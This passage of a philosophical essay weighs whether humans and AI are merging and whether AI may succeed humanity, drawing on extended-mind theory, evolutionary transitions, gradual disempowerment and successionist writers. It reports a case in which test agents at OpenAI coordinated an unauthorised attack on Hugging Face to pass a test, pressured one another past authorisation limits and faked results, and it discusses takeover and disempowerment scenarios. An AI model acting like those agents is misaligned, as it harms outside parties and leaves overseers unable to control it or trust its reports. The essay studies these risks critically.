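If we nevertheless treat the whole agent as part of its user, then whatever the agent does, she does, and she can't blame it for a mistake any more than she could blame her hand. That seems reasonable for a wrongly addressed email but harsh for a break-in she knew nothing about. Treating the agent as part of her might also excuse her, though. People with alien hand syndrome, a neurological disorder, may find one hand unbuttoning the shirt that the other has just buttoned. The hand is part of them, but we don't hold them responsible for what it does. A user could likewise plead that she couldn't control her agent, and if we accepted this, nobody would be responsible for the damage.

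*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when a system functions as part of how somebody thinks, an institution that restricts it acts on the person and needs a much stronger justification. The user could switch off her own agent whenever she liked, but other people would need a good reason to do so. The paper argues that even a system that only supports thinking deserves some protection from abrupt disruption. Rita Leggett would probably have welcomed such a rule for her implant. But the rule would wrongly protect an agent that was attacking another company, unless an emergency counted as sufficient justification.

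The continuity argument depends on this description, because an agent that is part of its user can't be her rival. But this description fits the Hugging Face case worse than the others do.

### If the agent is a delegate

We might instead compare the agent to an employee or a lawyer, who acts for somebody else but can have different interests. In an English case of 1834, the judge said that a master is liable for harm a servant causes on a detour while on the master's business, but not for harm caused on "a frolic of his own". OpenAI's agents would be hard to classify under this rule. They were trying to pass OpenAI's test, which makes the attack look like a detour, but many had put their own tasks aside to help the others. A servant on a frolic can be sued, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages, so the victim gets nothing unless the user or the company that built the agent is liable.

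Switching off a delegate raises the fewest difficulties, because a client can dismiss a lawyer without proving the lawyer did anything wrong. But the right to dismiss is only useful if the client learns of a problem in time. By the time OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, Hugging Face had already locked the agents out.

People have long delegated work, so a defender of continuity can say that AI agents continue something familiar. But delegating work to others is different from merging with tools, and delegates have sometimes replaced the people they served. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks left most of the governing to an official called the mayor of the palace. In 751 the mayor, Pepin, deposed the king and took the crown. The continuity argument's fourth premise is that earlier steps changed humanity without replacing it. Pepin didn't replace humanity, but he took power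 from the king he was supposed to serve, and AI succession would be a change of that kind.

### If person and agent form a group

A person and an agent might also form a group with joint aims, as the members of a string quartet do. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher's broad version of the extended mind would suit this idea. In *The socially extended mind* and *The overextended mind* (2012), he extends the mind to what goes on within social and cultural institutions. On this view, a judge who reaches a decision with the help of precedents, procedures and other lawyers' arguments is thinking with an institution. *The overextended mind* also discusses the worry that this stretches the idea of the extended mind too far. The worry is reasonable, because a court can help a judge think while serving purposes the judge dislikes.

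Members of a group usually share responsibility for what they do together, although in a group of one person and one AI agent, only the person could pay compensation. Calling the agent a fellow member also makes switching it off harder to justify, because it suggests that the agent has some claim to stay. The first violinist of a quartet, for example, can't normally dismiss the cellist without asking the others.

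A group can also outlive its members. Two brothers may found a firm that is still trading a century later with nobody from the family in it. If humans and AI agents formed such a group, it could survive, and even prosper, after the last human had left or lost all influence. AI succession could therefore happen even if the group itself continued without a break.

The agents in July did resemble a group. They divided up the work, and one that proposed emailing a dataset's owner asked for consent and dropped the idea after another objected. No human belonged to this group. For most present uses, the comparison with a delegate seems the most accurate, since a user sets a task, leaves many decisions to the agent and may find that it did something she didn't want.

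### Brains have competing parts too

A defender of continuity can answer that this sets too high a standard, because human minds are not united either. A woman who has decided to give up smoking may still light a cigarette. Her craving conflicts with her decision, but both are part of her, so a conflict of goals can't by itself show that an agent is separate from its user. Most agents also mostly do what their users ask. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in these tests, and only about 1,200 took part in the message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents read about the attack and refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical".

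The argument about cravings refutes the simple view that parts of a mind can't disagree. The argument from obedience is weaker. An honest accountant nearly always does what the client asks but is still a separate person. The proportion of agents that behave well can also change quickly with circumstances. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent soon joined in.

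We can test the comparison by asking what keeps a craving and a resolution together in one person. Both depend on the same body, as do the two parts of the brain in Musk's argument. The woman has only one pair of hands, so she can't smoke in one place while keeping her resolution in another, and she can notice the conflict. The craving also can't move to someone more willing to smoke, or copy itself. If she coughs all night, the whole person suffers, which may eventually weaken the craving or strengthen the resolution.

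Almost none of this is true of an AI agent and its user. The agent acts through its own connections, so it can carry out its plan without reconciling it with the user's. A company can run many copies of the agent. The damage to Hugging Face did not count against the agents in the test they were trying to pass. Training can create some of the missing ties. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. That may make agents much better delegates, but it relies on people outside the system to decide what to reward and to check whether the effects last.

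In one exchange, an agent had paused because its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had been properly authorised. People give in to pressure from others in much the same way, but a smoker's craving can't be instructed by another person's craving. The first agent behaved much more like a separate party that others could recruit than like a part of anyone at OpenAI.

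### The four questions for the agent

A man who uses an AI agent to compare car insurance policies could do the tedious work himself if he lost the agent. A firm that had handed its bookkeeping to an agent and dismissed its bookkeeper would be in more trouble. METR's investigators were already dependent in this way. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

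An agent usually serves the purposes of its user and of the company that trained it. In July, many of the agents also tried to get a passing score by forbidden means and to help what they called the "collective" succeed.

People can check an agent if they look in time. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests. Checking later is harder because agents can interfere with the record. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained some faked results. The fakes it found were small and obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out better ones. The investigators also relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that the model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

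These agents worked for days without human direction, and some passed their unfinished projects to others before their own runs ended. They still needed OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack soon faded. When Hugging Face locked out the rest, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

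## The merger of two microbes as a model for humans and AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unlikely to be part of anyone's mind, partly because they had goals that nobody at OpenAI shared. But living things with separate interests have sometimes become one organism. The best-known case is the merger of two microbes well over a billion years ago, which some people who think humans and AI are merging treat as a precedent. The comparison fits the individual reading of "already merged", in which humans and machines form one evolving individual.

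### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

Nearly every cell in the human body contains mitochondria, small structures that use oxygen to release energy from food. They descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. Archaea look much like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. The archaeon may have engulfed the bacterium, or the bacterium may have invaded it. Together they gave rise to the cells with a nucleus that make up all animals, plants and fungi.

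A free-living bacterium typically has a few thousand genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, only 13 of which code for proteins. Its ancestors lost many genes outright, since a bacterium living inside a host needs fewer of them. Other genes moved into the host's nucleus.

A mitochondrion needs more than a thousand kinds of protein. The cell makes nearly all of them from genes in the nucleus, and the mitochondrion imports them. They include the enzyme that copies the mitochondrion's own DNA. In a laboratory, mitochondria taken out of a cell can keep working for some hours, but they can't maintain themselves or reproduce.

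### Agüera y Arcas on evolution by merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded a research group at Google called Paradigms of Intelligence, thinks that mergers like this one drive evolution and that AI is the next one. He calls the process "computational symbiogenesis", according to an event page from the Berkman Klein Center. Symbiogenesis is the origin of new forms of life through the merging of old ones. *Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (Agüera y Arcas, 2025) describes how his team watched "digital life" evolve in a random computer world, where small self-copying entities merged into progressively bigger ones. He contrasts this merging with the usual account, in which evolution works through random mutation and selection.

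He applies the idea to human history in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from the online edition of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He starts from eight major evolutionary transitions that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed in 1995, which run from the first self-copying molecules to human language and include the merger that produced the mitochondrion. In each transition, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as a whole, they divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

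Agüera y Arcas thinks the list should continue. Farming tied people to crops and animals, and cities then made them specialists. In the Industrial Revolution, humans entered a symbiosis with coal-burning engines, which he compares to the arrival of mitochondria because both released so much energy. Electricity then connected distant places, much as nerves connect the parts of an animal. He says that human brains did all the complex thinking in this system until the 2020s, but that AI systems that make complex predictions will soon outnumber people.

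Most of his evidence that these were real mergers concerns dependence. A nuclear explosion high above the United States could destroy most of its electronics. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, this would not have been a catastrophe, but he thinks it would now quickly cause mass death. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can feed themselves in the jungle without tools, would hardly notice. He writes that a city dweller cannot survive alone, just as a cell cannot survive outside the body.

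But a New Yorker can move to a farm and raise children there, while a liver cell can't leave the body and reproduce. Cities have much in common with the transitions on the list, since they divide up work and store information in new ways, but people and their machines don't reproduce only as a whole. The computer experiments show that mergers can build complexity among programs that copy themselves, but they don't resolve this difference, because a person and a chatbot don't copy themselves together.

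He also points out that older forms of life are still around after most transitions, and that cells with nuclei did not replace bacteria. This offers little reassurance about merging, because the bacteria that survived as independent organisms descend from those that stayed outside the merger. Altman and Musk advise people to merge with machines to avoid losing their place to them, but the bacterium that merged lost its independence.

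### Hayles and the post-human

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reaches a similar view without arguing from engineering. According to *We Are Already Post-Human* (Gardels, 2026), she thinks the idea of humans as separate, self-governing individuals dates from the Enlightenment and was never true. People have always lived in a web of other living things, including the bacteria in their guts. They now also live in what she calls a "deeply symbiotic relationship" with computational media such as chips and routers, which process and distribute the information people live by. If these systems all crashed, we could not fly planes or transport food. She considers us already post-human because decisions are spread across people and machines.

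Gardels adds that such a symbiosis makes it unclear who or what is in control. He also quotes Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, who says that we are "already in the Singularity" because humans and machines are fusing gradually, with no threshold.

Hayles is surely right that nobody thinks or survives entirely alone. But if people have never been separate individuals, we can't use interdependence to distinguish the present from the Stone Age, and we can't infer much from it about what AI will do. It can also be hard to see who controls a system even when somebody does. A passenger on a plane may not know whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying, but the difference matters if the two would land in different places. Hayles herself told The Good Robot that AI has serious risks as well as tremendous prospects.

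### What a new individual requires

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) sets a stricter test. A group counts as an evolutionary individual if natural selection can act on it as a unit. This requires that groups differ from one another, that they leave offspring groups that resemble them, and that the differences affect how many offspring a group leaves.

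A beehive passes the test because hives vary, they produce daughter hives, and the daughters resemble the parent, since the bees in a hive descend from a single queen. Human societies do not pass, even though one can displace another. Rainey compares such displacement to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain, where a population has spread but no society has produced a new one.

Hayles's example of gut bacteria shows how demanding the test is. Rainey says that a person and their bacteria would evolve as one unit if babies got all their bacteria from their mothers and picked up no others later, as happens with some insects and the bacteria inside them. But people also acquire bacteria from elsewhere, so even a partnership inside the body that our health depends on can fail to be one evolutionary individual.

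Rainey also had to explain how a merger could begin. Natural selection can improve the way a group reproduces only if the group already reproduces, and newly formed groups usually don't. His answer is that their surroundings can at first provide a way to reproduce. He imagines a pond where microbes form mats around separate reeds. When one mat grows too heavy and collapses, cells drift over from another reed and start a new mat to replace it. The reeds and the drifting give the mats a crude kind of reproduction, and selection starts to favour cells that build long-lasting mats.

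Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the principle with two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green. They grew mixed communities in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones, with about 100 cells each. When they randomly chose which communities to keep, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, the color of an even mix, both strains survived.

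The experiment shows that a rule imposed on whole communities can overcome the advantage of the faster-growing partner, but the researchers had to apply the rule in every round. Rainey expects that with enough time the partners would evolve ties that kept them together without it. His mathematical models support this, but the two strains had not yet evolved such ties.

### Why tools and language fall short

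Rainey considers the objection that AI is just another tool. A hammer can affect its owner's chances of survival, and people pass on improved designs, so by the same reasoning a carpenter and a hammer could become one individual. He replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond immediately, so people and AI could come to depend on each other much faster. This difference is real, but it doesn't meet his test by itself, because a woman's children don't inherit what a chatbot learns from her unless somebody passes it on.

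His later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), puts more weight on inheritance. It treats tools, language and customs as human products that then changed human evolution, while humans remained the unit that evolves. Language is the hardest case for this view, because children reliably acquire it and could hardly think as they do without it. But language also spreads between people who aren't related. A girl born to Hungarian parents and adopted in Lisbon will grow up speaking Portuguese, though her mitochondria still come from her birth mother.

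Some biologists think an earlier merger with culture did succeed. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model by Andersson and Czárán, in which a closed band of humans and its distinctive culture together formed a primitive higher-level organism, the "sociont". They date this to more than half a million years ago, and possibly two million. If they are right, the idea that humans and their culture form a single individual fits our distant ancestors better than it fits us, because few people now live in closed groups with a culture that nobody else shares.

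### Three ways humans and AI might pass the test

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that growing interdependence could eventually turn humans and AI into a single unit of selection. Rainey's 2026 paper sets out three possible routes.

On one of them, a powerful AI system lasts for a long time without having offspring. Its makers retrain it and keep the improvements, and Rainey says that today's language models broadly fit this description. The system can still affect human evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) notes that AI already influences who finds a partner and who gets an education or a job. If people who got on well with the system had more children, humanity would gradually change to suit it. In the extreme case, institutions might allow people to have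 children only in partnership with a particular AI system. But the children would be human, and no combination of human and AI would have reproduced. So on Rainey's account, the AI that people use now has not merged with them into one individual.

AI systems could also start to reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then form partnerships with humans. This is the closest parallel to the two microbes, which were separate lineages before they met. The partners might have conflicting interests, so each would need ways to punish the other or choose a better partner, as the large reef fish do when they chase away a cheating cleaner. Rainey and Hochberg warn that AI evolving by Darwinian rules could become impossible to control. Selection would favour the systems that got themselves copied most, which might not be the most helpful ones. The agents at OpenAI passed work on to one another in July,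 but they were not such a lineage, because the company launched them and they had no descendants.

Rainey thinks the clearest candidate for a new individual is AI that parents pass on to their children. In 2023 he imagined a law that gave every child a device containing a copy of what the parents' AI had learned. Suppose one family's AI has come to encourage early marriage and many children, while another's encourages long studies and few children. After several generations, the first family would have more descendants than the second, and there would be more copies of its AI. Selection would have acted on the family and its AI together, without anybody putting AI into human genes. Rainey sees a faint beginning of this inheritance in the old phones that parents already hand down with their apps and data.

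He suggests that a child should inherit the system from only one parent, as children normally inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. If mitochondria came from both parents, the two kinds might compete inside the child and harm it. He also worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what parents pass on, to make people serve its goals.

In 2023 Rainey called this kind of transition "imminently realizable", but the difference in timescales makes it difficult. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, while companies now replace their leading models within months. Company updates would have changed a baby's inherited system many times before she had children of her own. If every family got the same updates, their systems would lose much of what made them distinctive, leaving little variation for selection to act on. Each family's own records and preferences might survive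 the updates, so the transition is still possible, but it would need a strict rule that lasted for centuries. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the 2026 paper sets out what such a transition would require but does not predict one.

This could happen faster with businesses. Companies compete and differ, but they don't normally reproduce. Rainey thinks AI might change this by storing a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a form that others can copy. Suppose a delivery firm in Leeds runs its hiring, prices and routes through an AI system. It copies the system to Bristol, recruits drivers there, and soon has a second firm that works like the first. If the Bristol firm does well, it gets copied in turn.

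The firm version seems more realistic than the family version because a firm can multiply within months. It also shows that a merger might do little for the people in it. The Bristol firm inherited only the AI system and its routines from the Leeds firm, and its drivers are not descendants of the Leeds drivers. Rainey expects such firms to choose and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's decisions. A mitochondrion passes copies of itself to the next generation of cells, but a dismissed driver leaves only some data in the firm.

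A human–AI combination could pass Rainey's test without being a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that selection can act on a group that has no thoughts of its own, and that people and machines could think together more closely without becoming a unit of selection. He distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI. At the highest, the two would jointly keep and revise memories of events and use them across many kinds of thinking, under the person's goals and judgement. He says nobody has shown that this level exists. Otto and his notebook therefore don't support the individual reading, and an evolutionary merger would not prove that AI had become part of anyone's mind.

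### Which partner ends up in charge

Even if humans and AI became one individual, it would be unclear which was in charge, and the merger of the two microbes is not a reassuring precedent. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell, while the bacterium became a supplier of energy. Rainey concludes that humans could likewise end up in an "essential but subordinate role", because the controlling part would be whichever was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. Rainey and Hochberg have sketched a future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the hub for information.

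This undermines the continuity argument's premise that merging changes humanity without replacing it. AI succession can happen while humans live on, and a merger that left people in the position of mitochondria would be an example. Altman hoped that a merge would put everyone on one team, but a nucleus and its mitochondria also work together, and the nucleus holds most of the genetic instructions.

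The fact that humans made AI is no reassurance either, because something that comes from us can still work against us. Rainey discusses cancers that now spread from one animal to another, including one in dogs and one in Tasmanian devils. Each began as an animal's own cells and became a separate lineage that lives off its hosts and harms them.

Agüera y Arcas thinks that worries about who will dominate whom come from our history as apes competing for rank, and make little sense between species. For instance, it is hard to say whether farmers control wheat or the reverse. He sees no reason for AI systems to compete with us for food or mates, since they also depend on people and on the crops and culture that support people. He grants that the question of who dominates is less silly for AI than for wheat, because AI can imitate jealous and controlling people.

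Human cells depend completely on their mitochondria, but this dependence has not given the mitochondria control of the cell. Similarly, if AI systems needed people to run power stations, they would have a reason to keep some people alive and working, but not necessarily to let those people decide anything.

The comparison doesn't establish that humans would be the subordinate partner. People at AI companies still decide which systems to train, copy and switch off, which gives them roughly the role of the nucleus. A merger in which people kept those powers would not be AI succession. But their protection would come from keeping those powers, which they could do without merging.

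### A richer form of life, and for whom

Hochberg replies that a transition of this kind would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He adds that many of the great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and yet led to more complex and stable forms of life. He is right about the history. Without the merger of the two microbes, there would be no trees, whales or people. Mitochondria have also done very well if we measure success by their numbers.

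But numbers and stability are poor measures of how well anyone's life goes. Agüera y Arcas himself notes that nobody considers battery chickens big winners just because there are so many of them. He also cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that farming was disastrous for the health and freedom of individual people. Farming let the human population grow and prepared the way for cities and science. But by Agüera y Arcas's reckoning, most people escaped serfdom and misery only in the last century or two, so someone born into serfdom in 1200 had no share in those benefits.

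As far as we know, bacteria have no experiences, so losing its independence was not bad for the bacterium. People, however, mind losing control of their lives. Rainey considers a future in which humans evolved to live like social insects, with one woman bearing all the children and everyone else serving her. He thinks this future is almost impossible, but calls it "truly horrific" from the point of view of people alive now. The same standard applies to a merger with AI. A defender could answer that people born into the merger might be perfectly content, as dogs seem to be with their owners, because selection would have shaped them to fit it. That might be a reason for them not to regret their situation, but it isn't much of a reason for us to bring it about.

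Some of the bacterium's genes still work in the nucleus, and human knowledge might similarly remain in use inside AI systems. That might comfort someone who cares mainly about the knowledge, but it would not give people a say in what happened to them.

Unlike the microbes, people can discuss a merger before it happens and refuse some of the steps. A law tying every child to an inherited AI system would need lawmakers to pass it and parents to obey it. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary of Rainey and Hochberg's work, the outcome will depend less on technology than on what societies and governments do. In 2026, Rainey worried that people might not notice in time, because it is easy to keep thinking of something as an obedient tool if it started out as one. For example, a firm that let its AI system choose staff and then copied the system to new branches would probably describe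 the change as a software improvement.

### The four questions for the mitochondrion

The cell and its mitochondria depend on each other almost entirely. Cyanide can kill a person within minutes because it stops mitochondria from using oxygen. A mitochondrion removed from its cell can't replace its worn-out proteins.

Neither the cell nor its mitochondria have purposes in the ordinary sense, but we can ask whose reproduction their work promotes. Mitochondria normally pass from mother to child with the rest of the cell, so those that keep the cell healthy tend to leave more copies. But a defective mitochondrion can sometimes multiply inside a cell faster than the healthy ones.

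Checking between a cell and its mitochondria is very one-sided. The cell breaks down damaged mitochondria and reuses the material. A mitochondrion can send chemical signals that change what the nucleus does, but it can't rewrite a faulty gene there. If people took the mitochondria's place, the AI would check and replace them, and they would have few ways to correct it.

The bacterium's modern descendants have lost their ancestors' ability to live without a host. People today could still live without AI, though losing it would disrupt many firms for a while. AI systems still need people to supply their electricity and repair their computers.

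## From "already merged" to "AI may succeed us"

People already leave many decisions to AI systems. In *Instrumental succession*, Preston Estep (2026) expects this handover to continue and thinks it may eventually be complete. He also believes that humans and AI have already begun to merge, and that people should merge further to protect themselves against extinction and irrelevance. His paper is the fullest recent attempt to argue from the cyborg claim to AI succession.

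### How control could pass to AI

Estep starts from a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a machine with a fixed final goal would tend to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these things help with almost any goal. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it once it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom later developed the same idea.

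Estep doubts that this describes today's language models. He says they have no final goal and only take on the changing goals that millions of users bring to them. But AI companies do pursue the aims on Omohundro's list for their models. A company guards its model against theft and interference, stops rivals from copying it, makes it more capable and buys more chips and power for it. The company does this for its own reasons, but the model ends up as well protected as if it had pursued those aims itself.

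The company then hands some of this work to the model. Estep cites Anthropic's figures, which show that its Claude models wrote a few per cent of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The engineers now mostly direct and review. Estep expects their oversight to weaken further once the code becomes too hard for people to review carefully. He compares the process to a car whose self-driving system learns from everything the driver does and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel no longer works. He thinks the real handover is harder to notice because nobody planned it.

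This is a plausible account of how AI could gain control without plotting to, although the share of code a model writes is weak evidence of who decides what to build. The river comparison is less convincing. It fits a chatbot answering a tax question, but no user asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Estep thinks reported cases of AI scheming are probably imitations of human behaviour learned from text. Even if so, an agent that persistently imitates someone with a goal can do the same damage as one that has the goal itself.

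Estep wants people to stay involved for now and to plan when to leave particular oversight roles. For the long run, he suggests helping the major AI systems merge into one global system, because competition between them would be wasteful and dangerous. He argues a system without rivals would have little reason to expand destructively. However, people who disagreed with it would have no other system to turn to.

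### Two meanings of "merger"

Estep calls the merger of human and AI "a present reality". His evidence is that companies build language models from human writing, so the models use human concepts and reflect human values. A few paragraphs later he advises people to protect themselves by "continuing to merge with AI" and imagines hybrids that are far faster and more adaptable than any human mind.

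The word "continuing" connects two different kinds of merger. Suppose a retired nurse in Cork wrote an online post in 2009 about treating sprained ankles, and a company later trained a model on it. The model may now give better advice about ankles, but nothing has happened to the nurse. She doesn't rely on the model, it isn't part of her mind, and the two don't form one evolving individual. She could have died in 2015 and still have contributed to the merger that Estep describes as already real, so that kind of merger can't protect anyone from extinction.

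The merger he recommends would have to change living people by joining them to machines. Training language models on human text is no evidence that such a merger is possible, safe, or already under way.

Estep adds that a hybrid could represent one person or a group of any size, and that it "need not resemble biological humans", an expectation he considers a bias. But something can represent a person who no longer exists, as an executor does when carrying out a dead woman's wishes. If the hybrid need not contain anyone now living, the advice to merge is hard to distinguish from advice to accept a replacement. Merging protects people only if a global AI system could include them as real partners. Estep seems to see the difficulty, because he ends by asking whether it could, and he calls this perhaps the most important question humanity faces.

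### The same handover described as a loss

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar handover, as Estep acknowledges, but they regard it as a catastrophe. Their argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, and partly because institutions have never been able to work without people. They think the second reason, though less visible, may matter more.

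A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

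Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to treat them differently. They can use that income to keep the army and the wealthy loyal without answering to everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar behaviour from a state that lives on taxes from AI companies. Such a state might also automate its police and army, whereas governments today know that their soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

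Earlier machines did not remove this need for people, because they took over only particular tasks. AI may be able to do the rest as well. Firms and governments that kept people in charge could then lose out to faster ones that didn't, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people might live better than they do now but lose influence. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and can reach more people than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

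The obvious remedy is to tax the machines and give people the money, as the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) proposed for the United States in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. Taxes on robot companies would pay for pensions, and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth. Only humans would be able to vote, and their main task as voters would be to protect their pensions. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a plan would give the government power over people who lived on its payments, just as it stopped needing their taxes.

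The comparison with oil states suggests that votes would lose their power, but doesn't prove it. Norway grew rich on oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also notes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer now than in early 2025, though it could still be wrong.

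If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, Estep's hybrids would face the same problem. The human part of a hybrid would be secure only if the rest depended on it or if people had kept the power to direct the whole. Estep expects AI to surpass people in almost everything that gives them fulfilment, and he doesn't say what the human part would then contribute. Recent correspondence chess, in which players can use engines, suggests that it may contribute little.

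### Children of our minds

The idea that AI may inherit the world because it comes from us is much older than Estep's paper. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) began with the history that people now use to argue that we are already cyborgs. Human minds evolved for life in the Stone Age, he wrote, and people have coped with a more complicated world by dividing up work, memorising poetry, going to school and keeping written records. More recently, they have built machines that do some of their thinking without them. Essential human activity has therefore been moving out of human bodies and minds, and intelligent machines "may complete the trend".

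Moravec accepted that AI continues a very old process and concluded that the process leads to a world that can run without us. In the continuity argument, the same history is meant to reassure people that AI won't replace them.

Moravec thought this development was natural because humans inherit information both biologically, through DNA, and culturally, through example, language and books. He thought the cultural inheritance already held far more information than the biological one, and a fully intelligent robot would let it exist on its own. He called such machines "the children of our minds" and expected them to spread through space while humans kept the Earth as a kind of nature reserve. He wrote that whether humanity would then have produced a successor or transformed itself depended on one's point of view. He had been blunter in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described a future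 in which humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should not fear AI because it will descend from us. He defined a person's "genes" as whatever in them shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. For at least ten thousand years, he said, most human genes in this sense have been cultural. He argued that we are now giving AI systems our humour, music, law and love of liberty, which they will pass on to the systems they build, making them "literally our descendants". In his view, evolution has made us wary of strange rivals but also inclined to favour our descendants, even strange ones, so hostility to future AI is an evolutionary mistake.

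In the Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defended the definition and explained that a thing's descendants are the later things it causes that share its tendency to produce more of the same. A novel has descendants if it leads other writers to produce similar novels, and a kicked pebble technically has them if it knocks other pebbles along. He thinks advanced AI systems are far more valuable descendants because they will inherit so much from us and could last indefinitely.

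Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, relies less on kinship and more on the claim that succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect it: nobody governs the whole world or can get it to agree, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that power would pass either to AI or to "augmented humans".

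Patel accepted all four steps, but two of them are open to doubt. Countries can cooperate without a world government, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Power also doesn't always go to the most intelligent. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it. A superintelligent AI might have a much larger advantage over people than physicists have over presidents, so Sutton could still be right, but "inevitable" is too strong. His conclusion also treats succession by AI and succession by augmented humans as one outcome, though they are very different, since a world run by people with better memories might still be a human world.

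According to Torres's earlier Truthdig essay, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Sutton accepts that AI may "displace us from existence" and says we should not resist. In *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends greeting it with courage and pride. He argued at a 2023 conference that we might come to treat some AI systems as citizens instead of tools, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Agüera y Arcas, on the same panel, said that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans have driven many species to extinction, usually by hunting them or taking their land, not because they wanted to be rid of them. Absolute disempowerment could happen to people in much the same way.

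Kulveit suspects that such views spread partly because they make people feel better. In *The memetics of AI successionism*, he argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that seeing replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable eases the pain. Even if this explains some of the views' appeal, they could still be true.

Torres accepts much of the history but rejects the conclusion. Torres grants that early humans with stone tools were rudimentary "cyborgs" and that people with pacemakers or cochlear implants are cyborgs too. But these devices improve human lives, while the merge that Altman once described would turn people into beings of another kind. Torres doesn't say exactly where, between a pacemaker and an uploaded mind, improvement ends and replacement begins. A successionist could argue that the boundary doesn't exist if nobody can find it.

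### What small steps can prove

We can recognise a difference between two things without finding a boundary between them. Portuguese descends from Latin through generations of parents and children who could understand each other. The language didn't stop being Latin in any particular year, but most Portuguese speakers today could not follow a speech by Cicero.

Power can change hands in the same way. Suppose that each year the people of a town give AI systems one in fifty of the decisions they still make. After *n* years, the share they still make is 0.98ⁿ, which is about half after 35 years and about 1 per cent after 228. No single year would look like a revolution, and the townspeople's great-great-grandchildren might regard the arrangement as normal.

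A baby becomes an old man by very small steps and is one person throughout. We call him one person because he has the same living body, or because memories and attachments connect each stage of his life to the next, not because the steps are small. Anyone who says that humanity could become AI and still be humanity has to name something that would stay the same. Moravec named culture, but that isn't enough for people who mainly want their children and friends to go on living.

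Torres also sometimes infers too much from small steps. Torres describes students who let chatbots write their essays as taking a small step towards Altman's goal of radical merging, and compares the public to frogs in slowly heating water. People do get used to changes they once protested against, but a trend can stop, and the only result for a student who hands in a chatbot's essay may be a poor education. Gradual change even has an advantage over sudden change, because it gives people time to turn back, though they can turn back only if they have kept the means to do so. In Estep's car, the driver could take over again at first, but not after the steering wheel had stopped working.

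### Parts and successors

There is also a problem with using the cyborg claim to defend succession at all, because the argument needs AI to be close enough to us that its success is ours, yet separate enough to replace us. If AI is part of us and serves our ends, as Otto's notebook served his, then a more powerful AI makes us more powerful and nothing has succeeded us. If AI has its own ends and achieves them, the success belongs to AI.

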